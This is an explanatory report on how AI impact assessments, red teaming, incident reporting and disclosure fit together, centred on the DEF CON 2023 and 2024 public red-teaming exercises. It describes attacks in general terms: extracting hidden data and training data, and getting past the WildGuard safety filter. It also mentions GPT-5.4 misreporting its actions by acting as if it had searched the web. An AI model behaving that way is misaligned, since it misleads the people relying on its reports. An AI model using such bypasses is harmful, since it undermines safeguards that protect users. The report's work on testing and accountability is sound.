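# Red teaming, incident reporting and impact assessments for AI, and how they fit together

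## What the four tools are and what each can show

Governments and companies use four tools to check artificial intelligence (AI) systems and the organisations behind them. An impact assessment is a structured account of whom a system may affect and how, usually written before the system goes into use. In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make the system fail or misbehave. Incident reporting means telling a regulator or the public, or adding a record to a shared database, when a system has contributed to harm. Public disclosure means publishing safety information, such as test results, risk assessments and incident summaries. The duties fall on developers, which build AI models or systems, and deployers, which use them on or for other people. For example, a hospital that buys a diagnostic program is a deployer, and the firm that wrote the program is its developer.

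Many laws and company policies list several of these tools together without explaining how to use the results of one when applying another. How much that omission matters depends on what each tool can show by itself and on what "holding to account" means.

### Accountability

*LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots), calls accountability one of the most frequently invoked and most imprecisely used ideas in AI governance. It takes a more precise definition from Bovens (2007), *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, an article about the European Union rather than AI. Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask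 questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

For Bovens, those consequences can include a minister's resignation or bad publicity as well as fines. The forum doesn't have to impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose waste and leave it to parliament to act. But some consequence must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information.

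Publication alone does not meet this standard. Bovens treats transparency as only a precondition of accountability, since a public document may never reach anyone whose job is to scrutinise it. A developer that posts a safety report on its website has informed the public but has not yet had to answer to anyone. Impact assessments have a different problem. Accountability in Bovens's sense mostly concerns past conduct, while an assessment considers what might happen. It starts to matter for accountability when somebody compares it with what later happened and can demand an explanation for any differences.

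### Flaws, near misses and incidents

Suppose a navigation app directs drivers the wrong way down a one-way street. This is a flaw, meaning behaviour the system's makers did not intend, even if nobody has followed the directions yet. If a driver follows them but brakes in time to avoid an oncoming car, that is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. If another driver follows them and hits a cyclist, that is an incident, an event in which the system contributed to harm.

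Different people learn about the flaw, the near miss and the collision. Someone checking routes at a desk can find the flaw. Only the driver who braked knows about the near miss, unless that driver tells somebody. The collision probably leads to a police report, though the report may not mention the app.

Definitions of "flaw" and "incident" vary. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which covers how outsiders report flaws in AI systems, defines a flaw more broadly, as conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of a written or unwritten safety or security policy. It also uses "hazard", a term from safety engineering, for conditions that may lead to an incident. Some definitions of an incident include near misses and others don't, which affects what the public databases contain.

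### Where the tools come from and how they work

Impact assessment began outside computing. The US National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, made federal agencies write down the environmental effects of major projects before going ahead, and European data protection law later required something similar for risky uses of personal data. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023), a British survey of such methods for AI, found the same components in most of them. Assessors work through a set of prompts, often in a workshop, to identify risks. They then rank the risks, plan remedies, decide when to reassess, and communicate the findings. The ranking is subjective and depends on who takes part. Some methods leave it to the project team, while one for Britain's National Health Service brings in a panel of patients, doctors and nurses. An assessment can end in a recommendation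 not to build the system. But its findings are forecasts, and the institute warns that identifying a risk does not ensure that anyone avoids it.

Red teaming comes from military war games, which in the United States set "blue teams" against enemy "red teams". *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) traces the colour to the Cold War, when the presumed enemy was the Soviet Union. Computer security borrowed the term for exercises in which skilled hackers attack a network with its owner's permission. Its meaning became less clear when it was applied to AI, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University (2025). Testers typically learn what a model should refuse to do, then try one strategy after another to make it do that. Each example they find is strong evidence that the failure is possible, but CSET stresses that finding none does not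 show that the system is free of failures. The results also describe only one version of the system at one moment.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists the team's make-up and instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools among the factors that can significantly influence red-teaming results.

Incident reporting is the only one of the four tools that starts from events that have already happened. Its usual model is aviation, where NASA has run a confidential system since 1976 for pilots and air traffic controllers to report mistakes and near misses. In product safety, the law requires American manufacturers and retailers to tell a federal commission about defects that could create a substantial hazard. In AI, Bengio and colleagues use the term to mean keeping and sharing systematic records of cases where the development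 or use of AI has done harm, directly or indirectly.

Public disclosure has roots in company law, which requires firms that sell shares to the public to publish financial information, and in freedom of information laws, which give citizens a claim on government documents. AI developers publish "system cards" or "model cards", which describe how they built and tested a model, and some file transparency reports with governments or industry groups. Readers see only what the publisher chose to count. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from the developer Anthropic, whose card for its Claude 2 model reported that 4 of 328 test prompts drew a response more harmful than a stock refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to every prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card did not give the number of bad responses among them, so outsiders could not work out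 how often a user would receive one. Across nine disclosures by leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials.

| Tool | Origin | When | Who does it | What it produces | Who sees the result | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Environmental and privacy assessment | Usually before use, and again after large changes | The developer's or deployer's own staff, sometimes with outside experts or affected people | A document that lists risks, priorities and planned remedies | Managers; regulators or the public where rules require it | How the system really behaves |
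| Red teaming | War games and computer security | Mostly before release; sometimes repeated later | In-house testers, hired specialists, volunteers or programs | Examples of failures and of the inputs that caused them | Mainly the developer | That no failures remain, or how often users will meet one |
| Incident reporting | Aviation and product safety | After harm; after a near miss under some rules | Developers, deployers, users, journalists | Records of particular events | A regulator, a database's readers or the public | How common a harm is, or any harm that nobody noticed |
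| Public disclosure | Company accounts and public records | At release, at set intervals or after an incident | Developers, deployers, government bodies | System cards, transparency reports, public registers | Anyone who looks | Whether the information is complete, or whether anyone acts on it |

### One name for several jobs

The boundaries between the tools are less firm in practice than the table makes them look. In January 2025 the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group in Washington, published *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey of the field. Bogen found that people often use "auditing", "impact assessment", "red teaming", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, and warned that the words risk losing their meaning.

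The vocabulary matters because exercises with the same name can need opposite designs. Bogen argues that if a red-teaming exercise aims to discover harms nobody has thought of, the organiser needs a broad and varied group of testers who can explore freely in realistic situations. If the aim is to check whether a particular safeguard holds, specialists with a fixed protocol may do better. A law that requires only "red teaming" lets a company run the second kind of exercise while the public imagines the first. CSET describes a similar misunderstanding, in which people hear "we will red-team this model for safety" as a promise that the model will be safe afterwards, although the exercise only attempts to measure how safe it is.

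Bogen's remedy is to start from the purpose. The survey sorts the goals of assessment into four groups:

- informing, which means learning what a system's characteristics and risks are;
- evaluating, or judging whether a system, a safeguard or a practice is adequate;
- communicating, so that outsiders can understand the system and its effects;
- changing what organisations do.

It then places any exercise on two scales, scope and independence. Scope starts with exploratory work, such as open-ended red teaming or interviews with people the system may affect. It narrows to structured work, which follows a set list of harms, then to focused work on a single harm, such as a system's effect on elections, and finally to specific work with a defined metric, such as a toxicity score. Independence is how little control the organisation under examination has over the questions and the publication of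 the answers. At the low end, a company examines itself. In the middle, a reasonably disinterested outsider verifies its claims. At the high end, outsiders choose what to investigate and how to describe what they find.

An assessment's scope and its independence can vary separately. A company's own staff can run a very precise test, and an independent group can explore with no fixed plan. Precise tests are better at triggering action because a failed threshold is hard to dispute, but a field that settles on its metrics too early can miss the harms that matter most. Exploratory work catches more of those harms but is open to the criticism that it lacks rigour. Bogen concludes that no single type of assessor, scope or degree of independence can meet every goal. This conclusion supports using several tools but does not establish how they should be connected. The organisers of public red-teaming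 events made a fuller argument for combining them.

### What a clean test leaves open

Could a developer test so thoroughly before release that incident reports became unnecessary? The arithmetic is discouraging, even under ideal conditions.

If a tester runs 3,000 conversations, drawn at random from those that people will really have with a chatbot, and sees no failure, the failure rate may still be above zero. A chatbot that fails on average once in every 1,000 conversations has a 0.999 chance of getting through one without failing. Its chance of getting through 3,000 in a row is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 0.05, so it would pass the same test about one time in twenty.

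Statisticians conventionally draw the line there. The highest failure rate that still gives a clean run a 5% chance is the upper 95% confidence bound. Write *p* for the failure rate and *n* for the number of independent trials, and the bound is the solution of

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05,

which for large *n* is very nearly *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of this "rule of three" at a time when some were claiming zero complications from keyhole operations. Drug safety specialists use it too.

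With 3,000 trials and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If the chatbot then has 10 million conversations, that rate would mean 10,000 failures. The true number might be lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. Rarer failures are more likely to be missed. A chatbot that fails once in 10,000 conversations has a 74% chance of passing the 3,000-trial test, and would then fail about 1,000 times in 10 million conversations. At one failure in 100,000, the chance of passing is 97%, with about 100 failures to follow. Those 100 failures would hardly matter if each were a clumsy sentence, but they would matter a lot if each were advice that put someone in hospital.

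Bigger tests help, but the number of trials needed rises quickly as harms get rarer. Kaur calculates that to keep the chance of a false all-clear below 5%, a tester needs about 3,000 trials for a harm rate of 0.1% and about 300,000 for a rate of 0.001%. The largest of the eight test sets in Kaur's review had 2,100 items. For harms that occur 1% of the time, 299 clean trials meet the same standard, and seven of the eight sets are large enough. The problem is rare harms in systems that very many people use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) also notes that even a test drawn from exactly the right population can miss failures, because real use often involves orders of magnitude more queries than the test.

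### Why red teaming does not give even that bound

The calculation assumes that the trials are a random sample of real use and are independent of one another, but red teamers deliberately violate both assumptions.

Red-teamers search for failures using prompts based on their own ideas about where the system is weak, so a clean result limits the failure rate only on prompts of that kind. In Kaur's extreme example, the failures occur on inputs that testers almost never try but users enter constantly. The test can then come back clean while nearly every real use fails. Ruling this out takes evidence about how test prompts relate to real ones, which more test prompts alone do not provide.

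A good red-teamer's attempts are not independent, because each one draws on what the last revealed. On Kaur's account, an expert who sends a hundred probes, adapting each to the previous reply, has run only one trial. Thirty such experts working separately would send 3,000 prompts but complete only 30 trials. If none succeeded, the rule of three would give an upper bound of roughly 10% on how often such a campaign succeeds. That bound does not apply to how often an ordinary user meets a failure.

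*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI data to compare failure rates in real ChatGPT traffic with those on a standard test made of prompts that had provoked misbehaviour in the past. The test isn't red teaming proper, but its prompts were also chosen for their difficulty. Four successive models failed 0.0% of the selected prompts on extremist content, yet in real traffic they produced such content at rates between 0.1 and 4.6 per 100,000 replies. At the highest rate, 10 million replies would contain about 460 cases. For sexual content, the test overstated the rate instead. GPT-5.4 failed 6.7% of the selected prompts but only about 0.11% of the time in real use. No fixed correction would therefore convert test results into real-world rates.

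Kaur also offers a fair defence of red teaming. Suppose a team's attacks succeed 90% of the time against unsafe models and 10% of the time against acceptable ones. A single failed campaign then shifts the odds towards "acceptable" by a factor of nine. A fixed set of prompts aimed at a one-in-a-thousand harm would need about 4,400 clean results to match that, so skilled attackers can be far more informative than bulk testing. But this calculation requires knowing both success rates, which means trying the same attack on a model already known to be unsafe. Kaur writes that laboratories often build such models but almost none report the rate. The calculation also only helps to decide whether a model is unsafe or acceptable, not how many people it will harm.

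Williams and colleagues propose a method that comes closer to a random draw. They take real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and let the new model write the next reply. Most of their forecasts fell within a factor of two to five of the rate they later measured. Their worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on how often it used a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2. They also acknowledge that simulating 1 million conversations would probably not reveal a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million.

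Incident reports catch some of what this misses because they come from varied, real use. But a file of 40 reports doesn't show whether 40 people were harmed or 4,000, or how many uses went well. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that guidance from drug regulators, who have long experience with this problem, advises against using the rate of voluntary reports to state how common a side effect is. Reports are good at revealing that a kind of harm exists, but somebody usually has to test for it to learn how often it happens.

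### Four links

Going from a report back to a test is an example of a link, which is a rule or practice that turns one tool's results into another tool's input. Four links matter in every case that follows.

1. Assessment to test plan. The people who design the tests use the impact assessment to decide what to test. If the assessment of the navigation app names cyclists as people at risk, someone checks routes on streets where cyclists ride.
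2. Test finding to fix or revised assessment. When testers find a failure, the developer or deployer repairs it, or else changes the assessment to admit that the risk remains.
3. Incident to new tests and revised assessment. After a collision, testers look for the same error on other streets, and the assessors reconsider what they wrote about its likelihood.
4. All three to the public record. Outsiders can read the assessment, the test results and the incident reports, or at least honest summaries of them, and can tell which belong to the same system.

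A written rule can link two of the tools without anyone following it. People can also link them out of habit, with no rule, and the practice can stop when the person who kept it going changes jobs. The evidence that a link works is therefore a trace in the later document, such as a citation of the assessment in a test report, or a new date and a changed paragraph in an assessment after an incident.

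## Public red-teaming at DEF CON, 2023 and 2024

DEF CON is a computer security conference that brings hackers to Las Vegas every August. In 2023 and 2024 its AI Village, a volunteer community interested in AI security, let attendees try to break language models. The first event gave participants a fixed list of failures to produce. The second gave them a description of one model, paid them to prove it wrong, and ended with a corrected description. Between the two events, researchers who had watched the first argued that red teaming is not enough on its own.

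### The 2023 exercise

The White House announced in May 2023 that leading AI developers would take part in the first event, the Generative AI Red Team challenge. The AI Village ran it with two nonprofits, Humane Intelligence and SeedAI. Participants tested eight language models, from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Each participant had a 50-minute slot, and some came back for another.

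Researchers also came from Data & Society, a research institute in New York, and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, which keeps a public database of AI flaws. They wanted to see where red teaming fits among the other ways of checking AI. Friedler, Singh and colleagues reported that more than 2,200 people took part, in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, a policy brief from October 2023. The organisers had set 21 challenges in advance, including getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, to assert that some group of people is less valuable than others, and to claim a qualification it can't have, such as a therapist's licence.

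Every challenge drew more than 1,000 submissions, for a total of at least 21,000 in two and a half days. The credit card challenge drew more than 2,000, and over 1,000 of those worked. Judges accepted about half of all submissions as showing a real vulnerability.

The figure of one half is less alarming than it sounds, because players were trying to make the models fail and had little reason to submit unsuccessful attempts for judging. Still, a mixed crowd that included college students, community advocates and security professionals could produce these failures in under an hour.

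The fixed list of 21 challenge descriptions limited what players could report. If a player noticed a problem that matched none of them, such as a model's advice getting worse as a conversation went on, the player had no challenge to submit it under and the judges had no standard for scoring it. Players also had limited time. Friedler and colleagues conclude that the design ruled out finding "unknown unknowns", meaning failures that nobody had thought to look for. Some participants felt that this meant the event was not red teaming at all, and the closing session included a discussion of whether to call it something else.

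But the list existed because judges who face thousands of submissions over a weekend need to know what counts as a success. In Bogen's terms, the exercise was structured rather than exploratory.

The organisers sorted the challenges under the principles of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 White House statement of what people should expect from automated systems. Those principles are very general, and Friedler and colleagues mention no impact assessment of any of the eight models. Such an assessment might have helped the organisers identify whom a particular chatbot could hurt and how. So the first of the four links, from assessment to test plan, seems to have been missing.

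### Why red teaming needs company

The policy brief uses the event to argue about red teaming in general. Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Red teaming gives a clear result only when people agree beforehand on what counts as a failure.
2. Some of the harms people most fear from AI, such as unfair treatment, have no agreed definition and depend on where and on whom someone uses the system.
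3. A red team learns only about the inputs it tries, so it can't guarantee that the system is safe on all the others.
4. Finding a flaw doesn't fix it. Somebody needs a plan, the staff and the authority to act.
5. Therefore red teaming can't hold developers to account by itself. It needs impact assessments, external audits and public consultation beside it, and the resources for repairs should be in place before the exercise begins.

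The arithmetic of clean test results supports the third premise, and few people would dispute the fourth. The argument depends mostly on whether red teaming fails where people disagree about the harm.

People can easily agree on whether a model has revealed a credit card number. Fairness is harder to judge because people disagree about what it requires, and because judging it usually takes a comparison. If a model writes a lukewarm job reference for a woman, nobody can tell from that letter alone whether it treated her unfairly. They would also need to know what it writes for men with the same record.

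An organiser can partly avoid this problem by defining a part of a contested idea that can be tested. The DEF CON organisers did this in the challenge about a group's value, which specified that "valuable" could mean general importance, deservingness of human rights or moral worth, so that the challenge could be judged. But a hiring system could pass this test, never insult anyone, and still rank women below equally qualified men. Red teaming can handle the parts of a contested harm that somebody has defined, but the objection still applies to the rest, which can be large.

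The conclusion also assumes that the other tools do better on contested harms. The brief asserts this without much support, and it isn't obviously true. An impact assessment can't settle what fairness means either, but it lets the developer debate the question early with affected people and record the definition it chose. A red team or an auditor can then test against that definition. This is a better case for combining the tools than the brief makes, but it depends on the testers receiving the assessment.

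Inviting more of the public to red-team may not solve the problem. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a later and longer report from the same two organisations, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues drew on 26 interviews and observation of three public events. They noticed that such events let the public evaluate only systems that already exist. Someone at a DEF CON terminal can show that a chatbot gives bad advice but has no say in whether a company should have built it. The report also argues that red teams should examine the organisation that built a model and the society that will use it, as military red teams do, instead of only typing prompts.

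### Using several tools, and connecting them

People who say that red teaming is not enough may mean only that a government or company should use several tools, or they may make the stronger claim that it should also connect those tools by stating who passes which results to whom and what the recipient must do with them. A company would satisfy the weaker claim if its lawyers wrote an impact assessment, its engineers ran a red-team exercise and its press office published a transparency report, even if none of these people ever read the others' work.

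Friedler and colleagues recommend red teaming as part of a "suite" of accountability tools but mostly don't explain how the tools should work together. They don't specify what a red team should use from an impact assessment, or the reverse. They do demand resources to repair the problems that red teaming finds.

A week after the event, three members of the same group had come closer to the stronger claim in *Can We Red Team Our Way to AI Accountability?* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and Metcalf, 2023). They argued that the question is how red teaming fits in with impact assessments, audits, public participation and incident reporting, not whether it is worthwhile. "Red-teaming is not a plan", they wrote. It finds flaws so that somebody can improve an existing plan, which assumes that there is a plan and that its owner hears about the flaws. But the essay doesn't explain how the tools fit together.

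The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the US president on telecommunications, asked the public how to hold AI developers to account. *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations*, part of the resulting report published in spring 2024, describes two uses for a company's own assessment. It helps the company find risks and limitations and build its own expertise. Independent evaluators can also use the company's document as a main object of their analysis and check whether it is true.

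For example, a developer's internal assessment might state that its chatbot declines to give medical advice. An outside red team could read this and spend a week asking for medical advice in every way it can think of. The results would bear directly on the developer's claim, so the developer couldn't easily reply that it never promised the chatbot would decline.

According to NTIA, outsiders can do this only "to the extent that the assessments are made available", so the link between the assessments and outsiders' work is lost if a developer keeps its assessment private. The agency wanted both internal and independent evaluation, and thought the latter might be necessary for the riskiest systems. The comments it received were split on whether the law should require any of this. Anthropic recommended compulsory adversarial testing before release, while OpenAI preferred voluntary commitments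 on testing. NTIA thought companies might well do much of the work voluntarily, but that legal requirements may also be needed to hold them accountable for their choices. It left open who would enforce the link between assessments and outside work.

### The charge of security theatre

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University made a harsher criticism in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). They argued that presenting red teaming as the answer to every possible risk comes close to "security theatre", a visible precaution that reassures people without making them much safer. They examined the public record of six exercises, including the 2023 DEF CON event and the tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2, and surveyed 104 research papers.

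All six exercises found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model. Only half published specific examples of what the testers found. Developers proposed or made repairs but often gave no details, and Feffer and colleagues frequently couldn't tell whether anyone had dealt with a problem adequately. They warn that red teaming could become "approval-stamping", in which a company announces that it held an exercise but never explains what it found or fixed.

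They also found that a team's make-up affects its results. Crowds with short time slots pursued risks where success came easily, so harder ones may have gone entirely untested. Company insiders may never recommend blocking a release, since doing so would go against their employer's interests. Outsiders might, but they usually lack the power to make it happen.

In their survey of 104 papers, Feffer and colleagues separate harms that everyone agrees are unacceptable, such as leaking private data, from harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech. Sixty-nine of the papers dealt only with disputed harms, and 19 only with agreed ones. If red teaming works best on well-defined flaws, as the policy brief's first premise holds, researchers have mostly used it on harms it suits less well.

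The best reply to the charge is the same paper's finding that, in all six cases, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Because it found real problems, it wasn't an empty precaution. It's also unfair to treat a cancelled release as the only proof that an exercise mattered, since a developer that repairs a flaw may have no reason to cancel the release. The researchers acknowledge that they could see only what companies chose to publish, so better work may have gone on in private.

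The reply shows that red teams find problems, but the charge is about what happens next. A company can rebut the charge for a particular exercise by showing what it changed as a result. Feffer and colleagues list questions that would help establish this, including who will see the findings, who is in charge of the repair and how anyone will check that it worked. They make only the weaker claim about combining red teaming with impact assessments and audits, but their questions amount to the stronger claim about getting from a finding to a fix.

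### A flaw is a broken promise

The 2024 event was an attempt to create a process for getting reported flaws fixed. It drew on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a practice in computer security in which an outsider who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes. People in computer security have spent about 30 years working out the norms for this practice.

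In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) proposed adapting the security disclosure process for AI, and planned the DEF CON event as a trial. They saw two obstacles to using the process unchanged. Many AI problems, such as bias, don't fit the standard definition of a vulnerability, which involves a weakness somebody can exploit. People also expect AI models to make some mistakes, so a spam filter that lets one bad email through isn't necessarily faulty.

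They proposed judging each system against its own documentation. Developers would extend the model card to cover the system's intent and scope. *Intent* is what the system is for and how well it should perform. *Scope* is its limits, including problems the developer knows about and doesn't plan to fix soon. A flaw is then any unexpected behaviour outside the stated intent and scope.

One sample statement of intent in the proposal describes a program that detects malicious software and misses 10% of malicious files, so a single missed file is not a flaw. But suppose a tester draws 100 malicious files at random and the program misses 20. If the true miss rate were 10%, the program would miss 20 or more in only about one in 500 such tests, so the tester has good evidence that the stated rate is wrong. If the tester had picked the 100 trickiest files instead, the same 20 misses would be little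 evidence of that. For this reason, the proposal lets a developer reject a report on statistical grounds. The person who filed it can then appeal to an independent panel, which can ask for the developer's data.

This approach has a loophole, since a developer can avoid breaking promises by making none. Cattell and colleagues note that the French company Mistral's card for an early model was too sparse to use. As a partial remedy, they suggest that once enough people use a model for some purpose, that purpose should count as in scope whether or not the developer listed it.

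### The 2024 exercise, step by step

The target was OLMo, an open language model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. A separate model, WildGuard, screened its conversations for harmful content. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024), written partly by members of the team that judged the entries, describes how the organisers opened the event by telling a room of hackers that they would fail to find any flaws. The organisers were joking, because they had deliberately written claims into the model card that OLMo could not meet.

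A successful entry went through six steps.

1. **Stated purpose.** The model card presented OLMo as suitable for all common uses of a language model, with WildGuard to stop harmful ones. It included test scores as evidence.
2. **Finding.** A participant looked for behaviour that contradicted the card. The software logged every prompt and every reply, so nobody could show the judges the failures and hide the successes.
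3. **Flaw report.** The participant wrote an argument that the logged results violated the card. The judging criteria were whether the problem was significant, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the documentation.
4. **Vendor panel.** Staff from the Allen Institute and from UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation that worked with it on OLMo, sat at a table in the corner of the room. They made quick checks first and read in full only the reports that passed. Most went back to their writers at the first check, and volunteers helped people to improve them.
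5. **Bounty.** The panel paid $50 for an interesting single example and $500 for proof of a systematic failure.
6. **Changed documentation.** Where a report showed that the card was wrong or incomplete, the panel could rewrite it. The organisers published a comparison of the old and new versions.

Over two days in 2024, 495 participants submitted 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 on offer. In 2023, about 2,200 people made more than 21,000 submissions. The drop makes sense, because showing that a model systematically falls short of what was promised takes much longer than getting one bad output from it.

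One participant, a security engineer, first submitted single prompts that got past the safety filter and was annoyed when the panel rejected them. A filter that blocks most harmful requests will still miss some, and one miss doesn't show whether the filter is worse than advertised. After several conversations with the panel, the engineer learned to demonstrate patterns of failure instead, and earned $2,350, almost a third of all the money paid.

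Another participant, a policy researcher, read the card more literally and reasoned that if OLMo supported all common uses, it presumably supported legal advice. The researcher showed that OLMo readily gave such advice and that some of it was wrong or made up. The panel changed the card to say that nobody should use OLMo for legal advice.

McGregor and colleagues connect that change to two entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm, in which lawyers filed court papers citing cases a chatbot had invented. They write that the new wording "substantially reduces the likelihood" of similar harm among responsible users of OLMo.

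This seems optimistic. The edit didn't change the model, so a lawyer who never opens the card will get the same invented cases. Other documentation from the Allen Institute had already disclaimed legal advice, but participants hadn't seen it, so part of what the researcher exposed was a gap between two documents. McGregor and colleagues also don't report that the two incidents led anyone to run the test. The policy researcher got the idea for the test from reading the card, so the match with the incidents illustrates what using incidents to choose tests could achieve, but it isn't a case of someone doing so.

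Still, findings led to a revised card, and anyone can verify this by comparing the two published versions. Friedler and colleagues describe no equivalent from the 2023 exercise.

### What went wrong in 2024

The organisers had three months to prepare and combined four pieces of software. None of them let participants mark a reply as safe or unsafe, so participants had to describe their judgements in free text. McGregor and colleagues consider a way to mark replies the most useful feature they could add.

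Reviewing the 200 reports took a lot of work, and the panel compares each one to a scientific paper in need of peer review. During the first day, the panel introduced the $50 awards to keep people motivated, but these attracted many single examples of ways past the filter, which participants could mass-produce. At the end of that day, the panel stopped paying for such examples unless the participant could show a more general failure.

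Some reports raised questions that no rule could settle. Whether a reply is harmful may depend on why the user wants the information, and a religious image that is illegal in one country may be celebrated in another. Contested harms were therefore still a problem, even though the exercise measured the model against its own card. If a card says the model blocks "harmful" requests, someone still has to decide which requests are harmful. Judging other reports required knowledge of law or chemistry. The panel had access to legal experts, but it thought it had coped partly because the hackers' reports were so similar.

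The panel also discovered, only while processing the reports, that the safety filter had not been working as expected. When WildGuard flagged a conversation, the system asked OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, instead of inserting a refusal automatically. This made the safeguards easier to get around. A separate card for each model wouldn't have revealed the weakness, because it lay in how the two worked together.

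Dropping the fixed list of challenges added less variety than one might expect. The vast majority of reports concerned the filter, because DEF CON's hackers enjoy getting past barriers and are good at it. The legal advice finding came from someone with a different background. An open brief makes surprising findings possible, but getting many of them requires participants with varied backgrounds.

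The legal advice case also raises the question of how to write a model card. OLMo's card allowed every use by default and excluded those that turned out to be unsafe. The opposite approach is to list the approved uses and treat the rest as unsupported, as engineers do when they certify a machine for particular conditions. McGregor and colleagues expect the best solution to combine the two. They also suggest that a developer without the expertise to judge reports about some use should consider prohibiting it.

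The event also departed from the plan in who settled disputes between testers and the developer. Cattell and colleagues had wanted independent experts to do it, but according to McGregor and colleagues, people from OLMo's own safety programme ruled on the reports, while volunteers argued the participants' side. The Allen Institute appears to have judged generously. But a company with more to lose would be judging complaints against itself, which would make it both the actor and the forum in Bovens's terms.

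### Proposals for the world outside the conference

At DEF CON, the developer invited the testers, supplied the software and offered to pay them. Most people who find a flaw in a commercial chatbot have none of these advantages. They may not know whom to tell, and testing for flaws may break the company's terms of service, which often forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection.

In July 2023, leading developers voluntarily committed at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Almost a year later, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation in Washington, judged that few had kept this commitment. Some paid for reports of security holes, but few encouraged safety research or protected the people who did it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), summarised by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, examined seven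 top developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection. Some companies had suspended researchers who reported flaws.

Feffer and colleagues describe how researchers told OpenAI that they could make ChatGPT reveal some of its training data. The researchers published their findings 90 days later. OpenAI then made the attack less likely to succeed and changed its terms of use to forbid it. The repair protects users, but the new terms could put the next honest researcher who checks it in breach of contract.

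As a remedy, researchers most often ask for a safe harbour, a promise that a company won't take legal action against people who test its systems in good faith and follow published rules. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for one.

A year later, 34 authors from AI, law, security and policy combined the idea with a reporting system. Longpre and Appel summarise the plan in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Testers would fill in a standard form with the system, the time, the steps that reproduce the flaw, the policy it violates and figures for how often the bad output appears. Developers would offer a safe harbour and pay bounties for safety flaws as well as security ones. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to every company affected and, after a delay, to the public.

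A weakness in one language model often exists in others, so a tester who reports it to only one developer may help that developer's customers but leave everyone else's exposed. The centre is meant to address this problem, which did not affect the DEF CON trial because it involved a single model. The delay before publication also matters because publishing early could give attackers a method that still works on other models.

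### What developers had adopted by 2026

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, read the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products, including changes up to August 2025. They found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% (48 companies) mentioned AI-specific problems. Nine companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, actively encouraged reports of these problems.

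The companies were much more willing to accept reports of some problems than others. Of the policies that mentioned theft of a model through its answers, nine accepted reports and one refused them. For hallucination, when a model confidently makes things up, one accepted reports and six refused them. Three accepted reports of ways around a model's safety rules and eight did not. Google argued that such tricks affect only the user who performs them and may be impossible to prevent completely, and Amazon saw no clear security impact that it could verify in problems of this kind. These rules are sensible for a security team with limited time, but they would have excluded the most consequential report from the 2024 exercise, about invented legal advice, at six of the seven companies whose policies addressed hallucination.

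Roughly one in five of the 264 companies had a policy with some form of safe harbour, or legal protection for researchers. Safe harbour appeared in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI-specific problems and in 18% of the others. However, a clause written for security research may not cover someone who is studying bias or bad advice.

In 2026 HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, published the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* to close this gap. A company that adopts the statement exempts good-faith AI research from conflicting terms of service and promises not to sue over it. If someone else sues, the company will confirm on request that the research was in good faith. Its definition of such research covers tests for any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which is broad enough for most of what happened at DEF CON. The statement protects only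 research on the adopting company's own systems and doesn't bind third parties.

Adopting the wording is voluntary, and the law behind it remains uncertain. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, HackerOne's chief legal officer said this policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. The article names no developer that had adopted the new text, and it describes OpenAI and Anthropic as controlling outside testing more tightly. OpenAI selects its own network of red-teamers, some of whom work as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to coordinate the timing with the company.

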